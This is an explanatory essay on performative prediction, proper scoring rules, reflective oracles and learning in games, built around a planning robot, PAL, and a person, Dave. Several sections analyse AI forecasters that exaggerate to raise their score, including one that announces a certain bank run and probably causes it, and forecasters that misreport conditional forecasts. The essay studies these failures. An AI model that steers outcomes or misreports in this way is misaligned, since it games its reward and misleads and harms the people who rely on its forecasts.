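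A forecaster who does not know R can look for a fixed point by publishing a forecast, measuring the result and using that result as the next forecast. If the traffic service starts at 20%, its next forecasts are 74%, 31%, 65% and 38%. Each error is four-fifths the size of the one before, so the forecasts close in on 50%. But if commuters reacted more strongly, with R(y) = 1 − y, the forecasts would alternate between 20% and 80% forever, even though 50% would still be correct.

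In the bank example, the newspaper's first forecast determines whether the bank is likely to survive. If the newspaper first forecasts a 50% chance of a run, the actual chance is 47.6%, and repeated corrections bring the forecast down to 10%. If it starts at 70%, the actual chance is 71.8%, and the forecast climbs to 90%. A forecast of 60% is also correct, but if the newspaper starts even slightly above or below it, repeated corrections move the forecast further away.

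Machine-learning engineers do something similar when they retrain a model on fresh data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a theorem, which Juan Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020, about when this settles down. It uses three quantities:

- ε is the most that the data can shift when the model changes by one unit.
- γ is a minimum for how sharply the loss, the measure of error, curves as the model's settings change.
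- β is a maximum for how fast the slope of the loss changes when the data change.

Retraining converges on a single model if ε is less than γ/β. Each round cuts the remaining distance to that model to at most εβ/γ of what it was. For a forecast of one number with squared error as the loss, γ and β are equal, so the data must shift by less than the forecast does. On the bridge, the data shift by 0.8 times as much as the forecast. Retraining may never settle if the loss does not meet the conditions on its shape or if people react too strongly.

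### Stable and optimal predictions

In the same framework, a prediction can be good in two senses. Let D(θ) be the data that result from using model θ, and let Risk(θ, D) be the model's average loss on data D.

A model θ* is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that θ* produces. In symbols, θ* minimises Risk(θ, D(θ*)). A model is performatively optimal if it minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)), which is each candidate's loss on the data that candidate would produce.

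Engineers can use the data they already have to test whether a model is stable, but not whether it is optimal, because the data do not show how people would have reacted to a different model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, in which nothing people hear challenges what they believe.

An optimal model never has a higher loss than a stable one. It can lower its loss in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning (predicting people better as they are) and steering (changing people so that they are easier to predict).

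### What a forecaster gains by exaggerating

Rewarding forecasters for accuracy may not produce fixed points, because the usual scoring rules assume that the forecast does not affect the event. These rules are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the highest expected score only by reporting exactly what she believes. The quadratic rule, for example, gives a score of 1 minus the squared error. If the forecast is y, the score is 1 − (1 − y)² when the event happens and 1 − y² when it does not.

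Suppose an AI forecasts whether a concert will sell out, and a high forecast makes people hurry to buy tickets. A forecast of 70% would be correct, and each point above that raises the true chance by a quarter of a point. If the AI says 70%, its expected score is 0.79. If it says 80%, the true chance is only 72.5%, but its expected score rises to 0.795. Even this small gain would lead a score-maximising forecaster to say 80%, which is 7.5 points too high.

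The derivative of the expected score shows why. Under the quadratic rule, it is

2(R(y) − y) + R′(y)(2y − 1),

where R′(y) is the rate at which the true chance changes with the forecast. The first term is the reward for moving closer to the truth. The second is the reward for making the event more predictable. At a fixed point the first term is zero, but the second is zero only if the forecast has no influence there or the fixed point happens to be 50%. At the concert's fixed point of 70%, the derivative is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, so a slightly higher forecast scores better. The forecaster goes on exaggerating until the growing error cancels the gain, which happens at 80%.

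Oesterheld and colleagues derived the corresponding formula for every differentiable scoring rule. They proved that if the reaction is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that the best report is a fixed point strictly between the extremes is zero. In the blog post that grew into the paper, *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, they compare the forecaster to a trader who holds many securities that pay out if a candidate wins. She may buy more at a small loss if the purchase makes the candidate more likely to win, because this raises the value of the securities she already holds.

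Under the quadratic rule, the correct forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected score of 0.91. But if the AI announces that a run is certain, the chance of a run becomes 94.6% and the expected score rises to 0.946. No other forecast scores higher, so an AI that maximises this score would announce a certain run and probably bring down the bank.

The direction of the exaggeration depends on how people react. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, found that when reactions move an event's probability towards the forecast, forecasters overstate chances above 50% and understate those below it. The pattern reverses if a confident forecast makes the result closer, for instance because a candidate's supporters think she has won and stay at home.

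For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that make the error as small as one likes, if there is a known limit on how strongly people react. Under these rules, however, a human forecaster might stand to earn millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two-thirds but only a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes and the quadratic rule, the average error was about as large as moving seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another.

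Chan suggests paying forecasters a fixed fee and fining them when an audit finds that they have misreported. This removes the reward for steering, but Chan's audits are more likely to catch a forecast the further it is from the true probability, which an auditor may not know. It is also unclear how to fine an algorithm.

### Calibration without a fixed point

Calibration is a less demanding aim. For example, when a calibrated forecaster says an event has a 70% chance, it happens 70% of the time. Perdomo proved that forecasters can always get as close to calibration as they like, even if a small change in the forecast can cause a large change in people's reactions, as long as the outcomes stay within a known range.

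The proof treats the public as an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. One suitable method works as follows:

1. For each possible forecast, add up the past errors (outcome minus forecast), giving more weight to those from similar cases and similar forecasts. A positive total means that forecasts like this one have tended to be too low.
2. Choose a forecast for which the total is zero. If even a forecast of 100% has a positive total, choose 100%, and if even 0% has a negative total, choose 0%.
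3. After many rounds, keep the forecasting rule from every round, and pick one of them at random for each new case.

The remaining error falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of rounds. The method takes little longer to compute than comparable methods for data that do not react to predictions.

In Perdomo's jumping example, a forecaster can be calibrated by choosing at random between 50% and a number very slightly above it. The true chance is one point above the forecast half the time and one point below it the other half, so the errors cancel even though every forecast is wrong.

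This forecaster is also almost useless, because the event remains a coin toss and the average squared error is about 0.25, the worst any forecast could do here. A forecast of 0% would have cut the chance of the event to 1% and the error to 0.01. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor should steer events as well as match them. The bank example is a reason for caution, because there steering improves the score by causing a disaster. Neither calibration nor a low error shows whether the people affected are better off.

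### The Predict-O-Matic

*The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a story published by AI safety researcher Abram Demski in October 2019, also raises the worry about self-fulfilling predictions, but informally. It is about a machine that learns to make accurate predictions. An engineer in the story argues that the machine does not separate its answer from the observation it expects, so the probability of an answer coming true, given that the machine gives that answer, would always be one.

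Two days later, in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, the forum user John_Maxwell (2019) offered a prize for showing how such a machine could go wrong. He argued that it would not make self-fulfilling predictions by default. Its model of the world might include a Predict-O-Matic, but only as one more object, and its answer would not be available to it until it had finished computing it. Another user, Lukas Finnveden, replied that training selects whatever predicts well, so if the machine's predictions affect the data used to judge it, training should eventually favour a version that finds fixed points.

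Demski's reply describes how this could happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a person often asks the machine what he will do, and tends to do what it predicts if he can see how. This makes him a little more predictable. The machine learns the new pattern and keeps the predictions he is most likely to follow, which makes his behaviour more regular still. As this repeats, they move towards a fixed point. If the machine learns to anticipate the process, it may predict the end of it straight away.

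What an AI learns to forecast depends on how it is trained, as Treutlein and Hudson explain in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. Suppose that after each concert, developers adjust the concert AI towards the forecast that would have scored better, taking the result as given. This training ignores the forecast's effect on ticket sales, so the AI can settle only at the fixed point of 70%. If the developers instead reinforce whichever forecasts earned the highest scores, the effect on sales counts too, and the AI learns to say 80%. Developers could also reintroduce steering by accident, for example by trying many training methods and keeping the one with the highest total score.

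Treutlein and Hudson prefer the first kind of training because the AI reports what it believes and does not choose among fixed points. The fixed point it reaches depends on its starting point and other accidents of training. This training is safer only if the fixed points are acceptable. For the bank, such an accident could still lead to a 90% chance of a run.

In a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, John_Maxwell accepted that a machine could drift to a fixed point through repeated use, even without knowledge of itself. He suggested asking it what would happen if everyone ignored its answer, and then what would happen if people took some particular action.

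### Forecasts with an "if"

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) work out a similar idea in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. Their example is a forecast of Covid-19 cases. If the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%, officials order social distancing and the outbreak stays small. If it is 50% or lower, they do nothing and there is a large outbreak. No forecast can be correct, because any forecast above 50% makes the true chance 0 and any other forecast makes it 1.

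The forecaster can avoid this problem by making two forecasts, one that a large outbreak is certain without distancing and another that there will not be one with distancing. If the officials read both and order distancing, both forecasts are correct, and they would also have been correct if the officials had decided otherwise. Climate scientists do the same when they forecast temperatures for several levels of emissions.

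Boeken and colleagues proved exactly when a diagram of causes and effects guarantees that this works. The diagram must show that, once we know which action the officials took, knowing the forecast adds no information about the outcome. This condition fails if the forecast also affects people directly, for example by frightening them into staying at home. It can also fail if the officials have private information. If they order distancing despite a reassuring forecast, they may have seen alarming figures from hospitals, so the same order can suggest a different outcome depending on the forecast.

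Forecasters can still gain by misreporting when their forecasts are conditional. Suppose the chance of a large outbreak is 50% with distancing and 90% without it. If a forecaster reports both chances honestly, officials order distancing, and her expected score under the quadratic rule is 0.75. If she instead claims that the chance with distancing is 95%, they do not order it. Her honest forecast of 90% without distancing then has an expected score of 0.91, and nobody tests the false forecast. One remedy that Boeken and colleagues propose is to reward the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the decision-maker, with a suitably scaled bonus for accuracy.

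A planner's rollouts are already conditional on its action. PAL predicts what will happen if it takes route A and what will happen if it takes route B. If Dave reacts only to where PAL goes, for instance by stepping out of its way, his reaction to each route is the same whatever PAL predicted, so PAL does not need to look for a fixed point.

But Dave's reaction may also depend on how often he thinks PAL takes route B, and therefore on what PAL predicts he will do. PAL's prediction then affects him through his beliefs about its policy as well as through the route he sees, so two PALs with different policies could take the same route and get different reactions from him.

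PAL could try to condition its forecasts on its whole policy, by predicting what Dave would do if it took route B with a given probability. In the coffee example, committing to a probability just under one-third would secure his help every time and cut PAL's average time from 60 seconds to about 50. However, Dave would have to believe the commitment, and PAL would have to keep it even though, once it expected his help, it could save time by always taking route B.

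Dave may also react to the reasoning behind the policy, such as the number of rollouts PAL has run. PAL would then have to condition its forecast on its own reasoning, including the reasoning that produces the forecast.

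## How can two agents that model each other be computed at all?

If PAL's forecast has to take account of the reasoning that produces it, perhaps no program can compute it. Matching pennies shows the obstacle in its simplest form. In Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, the two players are computer programs with unlimited time and memory, and each holds the other's source code. (Kleene's second recursion theorem guarantees that such a pair can exist, even though each program has to contain a description of the other.)

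Two programs can't each predict which side of a coin the other will show by first running the other. The first program would run the second, which would run the first, and so on without end, so neither would ever show a coin.

A better method of prediction would not help. The first program wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Both are deterministic, so the first must show either heads or tails. If it shows heads, the second predicts this and shows tails. But the first can predict that too, so it shows tails, which contradicts the assumption that it shows heads. The same argument rules out tails. The economist Ken Binmore concluded in 1987 that a machine may be able to predict its opponents perfectly, but not while it is also playing against them.

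The ε-grounded FairBot avoids the endless loop, but it copies its opponent instead of looking for a best response, and copying doesn't help a player who wins when the coins differ.

### Why a halting oracle does not help

To study tasks that no program can perform, theorists often imagine an oracle, a device that correctly answers a certain kind of question by unspecified means. A halting oracle determines whether an ordinary program will ever stop. A player with one could check that its opponent's program stops and then safely run it.

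This works against an ordinary program, but the oracle's answers do not cover an opponent that has its own halting oracle. A stronger oracle could cover programs that use the first oracle, but not programs that use the stronger one. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, describes the same difficulty in the theory of prediction. For any deterministic oracle, the programs that use it cannot exactly compute the best predictor for their own class.

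### The reflective oracle

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano's solution is an oracle that answers questions about programs that use the same oracle, and answers some of them at random. A query (M, p) is roughly the question of whether the program M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p, where p is a fraction from 0 to 1. M may toss coins and consult the oracle, but it must stop with probability 1 and output 0 or 1.

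The oracle O is reflective if it meets two conditions for every query:

- If M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p, O always answers 1.
- If M outputs 1 with a probability less than p, O always answers 0.

If the probability is exactly p, O may give either answer or choose between them at random, in any proportion. It makes each random choice afresh, so it may answer the same query differently when asked twice.

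A program can use these yes-or-no answers to estimate the probability that M outputs 1. It first checks whether the probability is above one-half, then checks one-quarter or three-quarters depending on the answer, and so on. Ten queries narrow the probability to a range about one-thousandth wide.

The hardest test for the oracle is a program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Let M ask the query (M, 1/2), which is about M itself, and output 1 if the answer is 0 and 0 if the answer is 1. Write x for the probability that the oracle answers 1. M then outputs 1 with probability 1 − x, which leaves three cases:

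1. If 1 − x is greater than 1/2, the oracle must always answer 1. But then x is 1 and M never outputs 1, which is a contradiction.
2. If 1 − x is less than 1/2, the oracle must always answer 0. But then x is 0 and M always outputs 1, which is also a contradiction.
3. If 1 − x is exactly 1/2, the oracle may randomise, and x = 1/2 is consistent.

So the oracle has to toss a fair coin in this case, but other queries require different odds. If M asks whether it outputs 1 more than 30% of the time and then outputs the opposite of the answer, the oracle has to answer 1 with probability 70%, so that M outputs 1 exactly 30% of the time.

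Some programs may never stop. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. In the definition Kusum uses, the oracle treats M as outputting 1 with a fixed probability q, which can be anything from 0.3 to 0.5. The choice of q is arbitrary, but all the oracle's answers about M must agree with it.

### From answers to actions

An agent can use the oracle to choose its best action, even if other agents around it are doing the same. In the coffee example, action 0 is route A and action 1 is route B. PAL scores each trip as 1 minus its time in seconds divided by 100. Route A takes 60 seconds and scores 0.4. Route B scores 0.1 if PAL drives alone and 0.7 if Dave carries it.

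Fallenstein and colleagues describe the agent's surroundings with a world program, which simulates what happens and returns the outcome. They also need a counterfactual version, W(a), which returns what would happen if the agent's decision were a. For PAL, W(1) returns what would happen if it took route B, including whatever Dave would then do.

PAL cannot simply run W(1) and W(0) many times and compare the average scores. If Dave is choosing in the same way, each run would contain a Dave who is running simulations of PAL, and the loop would return. So PAL uses a third program, E, which works as follows:

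1. Run W(1) and W(0) once each and score the outcomes.
2. Subtract the score of W(0) from the score of W(1), add 1, and divide by 2.
3. Output 1 with the resulting probability, and otherwise output 0.

In symbols, E outputs 1 with probability

(u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1) / 2,

where u is the score. All scores lie between 0 and 1, so the formula always gives a valid probability. It gives exactly 1/2 if the two actions are equally good on average, more if action 1 is better, and less if action 0 is better.

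PAL then asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 more than half the time, and takes route B if the oracle answers 1 and route A if it answers 0. If Dave helps 80% of the time, route B scores 0.58 on average and E outputs 1 with probability 0.59, so PAL takes route B. If Dave helps 20% of the time, that probability is 0.41, so PAL takes route A. An agent with more than two options can compare the first two, then compare the better one with the third, and so on.

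PAL now decides with a single query. If Dave also decides with a single query, E finishes quickly even though it contains him. PAL never has to run E, though, because it only asks about E.

PAL cannot always choose an action by using the oracle to estimate each action's value ever more precisely until one is clearly ahead. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, point out that this method fails when actions are tied, since no finite precision can confirm that two values are equal. Such ties are not rare here. In matching pennies, the two actions have exactly equal value at the only equilibrium, so a program using this method would never stop.

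### Why these agents play a Nash equilibrium

In matching pennies, let 1 stand for heads, and let a win score 1 and a loss 0. The first player wins by matching, so its E outputs 1 exactly as often as the second player shows heads, while the second player's E outputs 1 exactly as often as the first player shows tails.

If the first player showed heads more than half the time, the oracle would always direct the second to show tails. It would then always direct the first to show tails too, contradicting the assumption that the first player mostly showed heads. A similar argument rules out everything except both players showing heads exactly half the time. Neither program ends by tossing a coin, so the randomness comes from the oracle.

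Fallenstein and colleagues proved that this holds in general. If every player chooses by this method, their strategies form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle meets its two conditions for the players' queries. Conversely, for any Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game with finitely many players and two actions each, some reflective oracle leads the players to play that equilibrium. One can construct this oracle by using the equilibrium probabilities as its answers to the players' queries, then finding answers to all other queries that are consistent with them.

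In the coffee example, if PAL and Dave both use the oracle, its answers must produce the consistent row of the earlier table, where PAL takes route B one time in three and Dave helps half the time. Neither has to work through the chain of reasoning about the other's reasoning.

Classical game theory has to list the players separately from the rest of the world. Here, Dave is just another part of PAL's surroundings.

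*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) extended the result to games with many moves, in which the agents also act optimally after moves that nobody actually makes. This matters for a planner that rejects a route because of how somebody would react to it. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, Dave could deter PAL from a route with a threat he would have no reason to carry out. The stronger result excludes such threats when everybody can see the earlier moves.

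### Does such an oracle exist?

The definition constrains infinitely many answers at once, and each may depend on the others. To prove that some set of answers satisfies every constraint, Fallenstein and colleagues use two infinite tables. One lists the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query. The other lists the probability that each program outputs 1, counting a partly run program as a separate program.

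They then define a rule for correcting the tables:

- Set the oracle's answer to 1 if the listed probability for the program is above p, and to 0 if it is below p. If it is exactly p, any answer is allowed.
- Work out each program's probability from its next step. If the program is about to toss a coin or consult the oracle, take a weighted average of the probabilities for the two ways it could continue.

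A pair of tables that this correction can leave unchanged describes a reflective oracle. The correct answer jumps from 0 to 1 as the program's probability passes p, but at exactly p the oracle may randomise, answering 1 with any probability from 0 to 1. The infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem therefore guarantees that such a pair exists.

For a finite list of queries, there is a more practical proof, which applies if the programs on the list make only queries that are also on the list and there is a limit on how many they make. Fallenstein and colleagues turn the list into a game with one main player for each query. For the query (M, p), the player's payoff is the probability that M outputs 1 if it chooses 1, and p if it chooses 0. Its best response is therefore the answer that a reflective oracle would have to give.

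A program may make the same query several times and needs an independent answer each time, so the game also includes players who copy the main players. Each copy plays a variant of matching pennies against another player, which forces the copy to randomise at the right rate. For two queries about programs that each consult the oracle at most twice, the game has ten players. Any method for finding Nash equilibria can then be used to find the oracle's answers.

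### How far a computer can approximate it

No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. If one could, a program could compute how likely the oracle was to answer 1 to a query about that program, and then do the opposite of the likelier answer. Its output would be definite, so the oracle's answer would have to be definite too, but the program would contradict that answer. A program that can only query the oracle can't do this reliably, because the answers can be random. Even if it repeated the query 101 times and contradicted the majority, the majority would also be random.

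Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that a reflective oracle can nevertheless be limit computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to each of the oracle's probabilities, although nobody can tell how close the current guess is. They compare this to an "anytime algorithm", which one can stop at any moment for a preliminary answer.

Their program starts with a list of all possible queries and builds up a table of answers:

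1. At stage k, give each of the first k queries a probability, in steps of 1/2^k.
2. Run the program in each of these queries for at most k steps, using the table as the oracle, and add up the probabilities of its outputs so far.
3. If these results contradict the table, try another. If they do not, go on to stage k + 1 and look for a longer and more precise table that nearly agrees with this one.
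4. If no such table exists, go back a stage and try a different one.

Each stage has finitely many tables, so the search can go back to any stage only finitely often. Since a reflective oracle exists, the search can always continue along some path, and the early answers eventually stop changing. But there are 729 possible tables at stage three and more than 10^30 at stage ten, and a program that models a person would need far more than ten steps. The result shows that the idea is coherent, but it does not give PAL a usable method.

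The result also implies that a program with access only to the reflective oracle cannot solve the halting problem, because the oracle's random answers give it too little information. If the program could solve the halting problem, it could compute the reflective oracle exactly and construct the contradiction above.

### Putting a limit on time

The forum post *resource limited reflective oracles* proposes a reflective oracle that covers only programs that finish within a time limit. If the limit were higher for larger inputs, which would be the natural rule, programs could exploit it. Suppose a program runs a long calculation for n steps and, if the calculation has not finished, queries the oracle about a version of itself that runs for 2^n steps. If the first version runs for 10 steps, the second runs for 1,024, and the third for a number of steps with 309 digits. Each version does only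 as much work as its input allows, but the chain would reveal the result of any calculation that ever finishes.

The post therefore requires that no program query the oracle about another program with a higher limit than its own. Only finitely many queries are short enough to qualify, so a computer could in principle find a consistent set of answers. If a program exceeds the limit, the oracle may return any answer.

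The restricted oracle would still be powerful. For example, it could determine whether any four-letter password opens an account, using a program that guesses one at random and tries it. There are fewer than a million such passwords, so if one works, the program's chance of success is greater than one in a million, and a single query can check whether it is. The post also argues that the oracle could solve any problem that fits in a comparable amount of memory, however many steps it takes, by having each program do a little of the work and pass its intermediate results to the next. This is a reason to expect the oracle to be slow to compute, because a fast method would solve all these problems quickly too.

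The post's author worked out these results in about two hours. One reader found the argument about memory unclear. The same reader noted that the proof of the oracle's existence was not yet rigorous, but expected that it could be made so. Fallenstein and colleagues' result for finite lists of queries also suggests that it could.

For PAL, the limit would have to cover all the thinking Dave might do before he reacts. If he thought for longer, the oracle's prediction of him could be wrong.

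### If Dave has no oracle

A reflective oracle picks one equilibrium for all agents, but its definition does not determine which. Suppose PAL and Dave meet in a hallway and can pass only if both keep left or both keep right. There are three equilibria: both always keep left, both always keep right, or both toss a fair coin and block each other half the time. Each corresponds to a reflective oracle, even the third, which is worse for both.

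In Leike and colleagues' search, the choice can depend on details such as the order in which the program tries the tables. Two engineers who ordered them differently might build robots that never got past each other, even though each robot had a valid oracle. Wyeth and colleagues accept that their results make Nash equilibria look natural only to the extent that giving all the players the same oracle is natural.

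Game theorists have ways of ruling out some equilibria. The forum post *mirix stanford report* adapts one of these, trembling-hand perfection, by adding a little noise to the oracle's answers. Suppose two people each gain if both agree to a deal and get nothing otherwise. Both refusing is an equilibrium, because neither can gain by agreeing alone. But if each might occasionally agree by accident, the other does better by agreeing. In the hallway example, a little noise rules out none of the three equilibria.

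Meulemans and colleagues constructed a different oracle, which answers questions only about the forecasts of one ideal predictor. It does not have to assign arbitrary outputs to programs that never stop. The tradeoff is that programs can consult it only a limited number of times, and the researchers' agents plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. The researchers do not know whether this predictor is unique either.

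The real Dave has no oracle, but this alone need not make PAL's predictions wrong. If a program could reproduce Dave's thinking, that program would never consult the oracle, and the definition covers such programs. For example, Dave might assume that PAL makes a mistake one time in ten, and the oracle would still give the right probability that he helps. PAL could then choose its best response, even if the two are not in equilibrium because Dave's action is not his best response.

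But PAL would need the right program for Dave, including the evidence he will have when he reacts. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that the agent's world program is correct, except for uncertainty the agent can express as probabilities. Without Dave's program, PAL's designers might be tempted to assume that he will follow his strategy in the oracle's equilibrium.

In the coffee example, this assumption does little harm. If Dave helps 40% of the time instead of 50%, route B takes 66 seconds on average. PAL still takes it one time in three, so its overall average rises from 60 seconds to 62. In the hallway, the same assumption could cause much more trouble. If the oracle has settled on left and Dave always keeps right, they will get in each other's way every time. PAL therefore benefits more from knowing which convention people actually follow than from a proof that some convention is consistent.

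PAL uses causal decision theory, so it compares the two routes while treating Dave's behaviour as fixed. An oracle-based PAL therefore misses the faster plan of committing to take route B slightly less than one time in three, which would get Dave to help every time.

PAL's prediction also depends on how Dave reasons. Meulemans and colleagues point out that two identical AI agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma will defect if they reason causally but cooperate if they reason evidentially. Dave and his copy are also identical, so if PAL wrongly assumed that Dave reasons causally, it could mispredict his reaction even if it had everything else right.

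With an ideal oracle, the situation in Holtman's story would also not arise, because PAL could ask about Dave without running a rollout, and there would be no copy of him to have an epiphany. But a real machine has to compute the answers. Leike and colleagues' search does this by running every program on its list repeatedly, for a little longer each time. If one of those programs is an accurate model of Dave, the search will create a great many copies of him and stop most of them partway through a thought. If Dave knows this, he has more reason to suspect that he is one of the copies, and PAL's prediction has to account for how he acts on that suspicion.

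## Can agents learn to predict others who are learning to predict them?

So far PAL has either known Dave's program or had an oracle that could answer questions about it. A real robot would have to learn how Dave behaves by watching him, while Dave learned about the robot the same way. The behavior each was trying to predict would change as the other learned. Many learning methods assume that the future will resemble the past, and here it may not.

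### A grain of truth

In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer found a condition under which this kind of learning succeeds. In their setting, the players repeat one game forever, see each other's moves and know their own payoffs. Each player starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to strategies the others might be using. After every round, the player updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and plays a best response to the updated probabilities, taking future rounds into account. A prior contains a grain of truth if it gives a nonzero probability to the strategies the others actually use. If every player's prior contains a grain of truth, the players learn to predict each other and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

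To see why a tiny probability is enough, suppose Alice gives Bob's true strategy a prior probability of 1 in 1,024, and that this strategy never randomises. Each time Bob makes a move that Alice gave a probability of one-half or less, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability she gives his true strategy. That probability can double only ten times before it reaches 1, so she can be surprised in this way at most ten times, even in an endless game. Meulemans and colleagues explain that, in general, the expected total prediction error is at most the logarithm of 1/w, where w is the prior probability of the truth.

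It is hard to find priors that meet the condition. Bob's list of strategies for Alice has to include her best response, which depends on her list of strategies for Bob. Her list has to include his best response, which in turn depends on his list.

Kalai and Lehrer gave an example in which this works. Alice and Bob play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, they get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until somebody defects, and will then defect forever. Alice's best response is to cooperate until she thinks Bob is about to defect, and then to defect first. Bob considers that strategy possible, so the condition holds. They either cooperate forever or end up defecting forever.

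Leike and colleagues point out that the example no longer works if the list also includes tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that Bob will defect forever from the next round and a 10% chance that he is playing tit-for-tat. If she is patient, she should defect in the next round, then go back to cooperating if Bob cooperated in that round. Compared with playing tit-for-tat herself, this earns her one more point if Bob defects and one fewer if he is playing tit-for-tat. No strategy on the list plays this way, because the original ones never cooperate again after a defection and tit-for-tat is never the first to defect.

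Bob could add Alice's new strategy to his list, but this might change his best response. Alice would then have to add that response to her list, and so on. The players need a class of strategies that already contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

Some lists of strategies meet this requirement trivially. If each player's list has a single entry, taken from a Nash equilibrium, there is nothing to learn. A list of all possible strategies doesn't work because there are uncountably many, so no prior can give each a positive probability. The computable strategies seem a natural compromise, but the best response to a prior over all of them is generally not computable, so it isn't on the list.

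### What the impossibility theorems rule out

John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that in many games no class of strategies can have four reasonable properties at once. Wyeth and colleagues summarise them as follows:

- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- **Caution and symmetry:** the class also contains simple variations of its strategies, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped.
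- **Purity:** for every randomised strategy, the class contains a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the randomised strategy gives more than some minimum probability.
- **Consistency:** each player always has a nearly best response within the class.

Matching pennies shows roughly how these properties conflict. Suppose the first player, who wants the coins to match, has a deterministic best response in the class. Swapping its heads and tails gives the second player a strategy that always shows the opposite side. By symmetry this strategy is also in the class, so the first player must be able to learn to predict it. Once he can, he will match it, but it always differs from what he shows. Purity prevents the players from avoiding this conflict by randomising.

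The theorem covers games in which no action is always at least as good as the others and a player does worse by openly committing to an action than by seeing the other player's action first. The Prisoner's Dilemma is not one of them, because defecting is always better in a single round. Kalai and Lehrer's example is therefore consistent with the theorem.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young reached another negative result in 2001 by adding a small random amount to each payoff. In matching pennies, a rational player randomises only if heads and tails seem equally good. If the random amounts can be any real numbers in a range, an exact tie has probability zero, so rational players almost never randomise. But if a player does not randomise, an opponent who learns to predict him can win every round. The players must therefore either fail to predict each other or fail to act rationally on their predictions.

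### A class that contains its own best responses

The solution that Leike and colleagues proposed in 2016 gives every strategy access to the same reflective oracle, the idealised device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. The class contains every strategy that a program can carry out using coin tosses and this oracle. It includes all the ordinary computable strategies, such as tit-for-tat and every variation on it. The argument that it also contains the best responses has three steps:

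1. Number the programs and give them weights that add up to 1, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A mixture of them predicts the next move by averaging their predictions, giving more weight to those that have predicted well so far. The oracle makes it possible to estimate each prediction, even for a program that might never finish. A program with the oracle can therefore compute the mixture, so the mixture is in the class.
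2. The mixture dominates the class. If a strategy has weight w, the mixture gives every sequence of moves at least w times the probability that the strategy gives it. A player who uses the mixture as a prior therefore has a grain of truth about every strategy in the class.
3. Payoffs in the distant future count for little, so a program can estimate the value of each action by looking finitely many rounds ahead. It can then choose between two actions with a single query to the oracle, as PAL did with its routes. The best response is therefore also a program with the oracle, and belongs to the class.

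The third step would normally require a more powerful machine than the strategies it responds to. Here the player and its opponents use the same oracle, so none of them needs a stronger one.

The 2016 paper suggested that this would satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions but did not prove it. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of its three authors, supplied the proof. They showed that in any computable repeated game, for every margin ε, from some point on the players behave almost as they would in an equilibrium where nobody could gain more than ε by switching strategies. In matching pennies, players who care mainly about the current round end up showing heads about half the time.

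This is surprising, because a Bayesian player always has a best response that does not randomise. But that response may lie outside the class, whose players let the oracle break exact ties, possibly at random.

Nachbar's theorem does not apply to this class because the class lacks purity. It contains a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle about program number t and does the opposite of what that program is more likely to do. No deterministic program in the list can imitate this strategy in every round, because program number t differs from it in round t.

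Foster and Young's argument fails for a different reason. The class is countable, so players' payoffs cannot be arbitrary real numbers. The oracle also has some freedom in how it handles programs that never finish, which affects the mixture's exact predictions. The oracle can therefore make two actions exactly equal in value where the players need to randomise. This is a valid answer to the theorem, but it is hard to see what would produce such exact ties between a real robot and a real person.

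### When nobody knows the game

If a planner also has to learn what its actions lead to, a grain of truth is no longer enough, as an example from Leike and colleagues shows. Two players play matching pennies without knowing it. The first, who wins if the coins match, repeats heads, heads, tails. The second always shows heads. The first could win every round by always showing heads, and the second could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads. But each is almost certain that any departure from the current pattern would lead to a reward of zero forever. Neither departs from it, so neither learns that this belief is false, and the first keeps winning two-thirds of the rounds and the second one-third.

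Leike and colleagues call such a prior dogmatic. Every prediction the players test is correct, and each player gives the true situation a positive probability. PAL makes the same mistake when it wrongly expects Dave to attack it on route B and so never goes that way. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) showed that unlucky priors can make even ideal Bayesian agents misbehave drastically.

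The remedy is Thompson sampling, which makes an agent act on one hypothesis at a time:

1. Draw one hypothesis at random, with the probability that the agent currently gives it.
2. Follow the best plan for that hypothesis for a while, as if it were certainly true.
3. Update all the probabilities on what happened, and draw again.

If PAL thinks there is a 5% chance that Dave is helpful on route B, it will act on that hypothesis in about one draw in twenty. It has to follow each plan long enough to get its benefits. For example, if each step counts for 10% less than the one before, half the total value lies in the first seven steps or so. As PAL learns, it commits for longer periods, so the part of the future it ignores shrinks towards zero.

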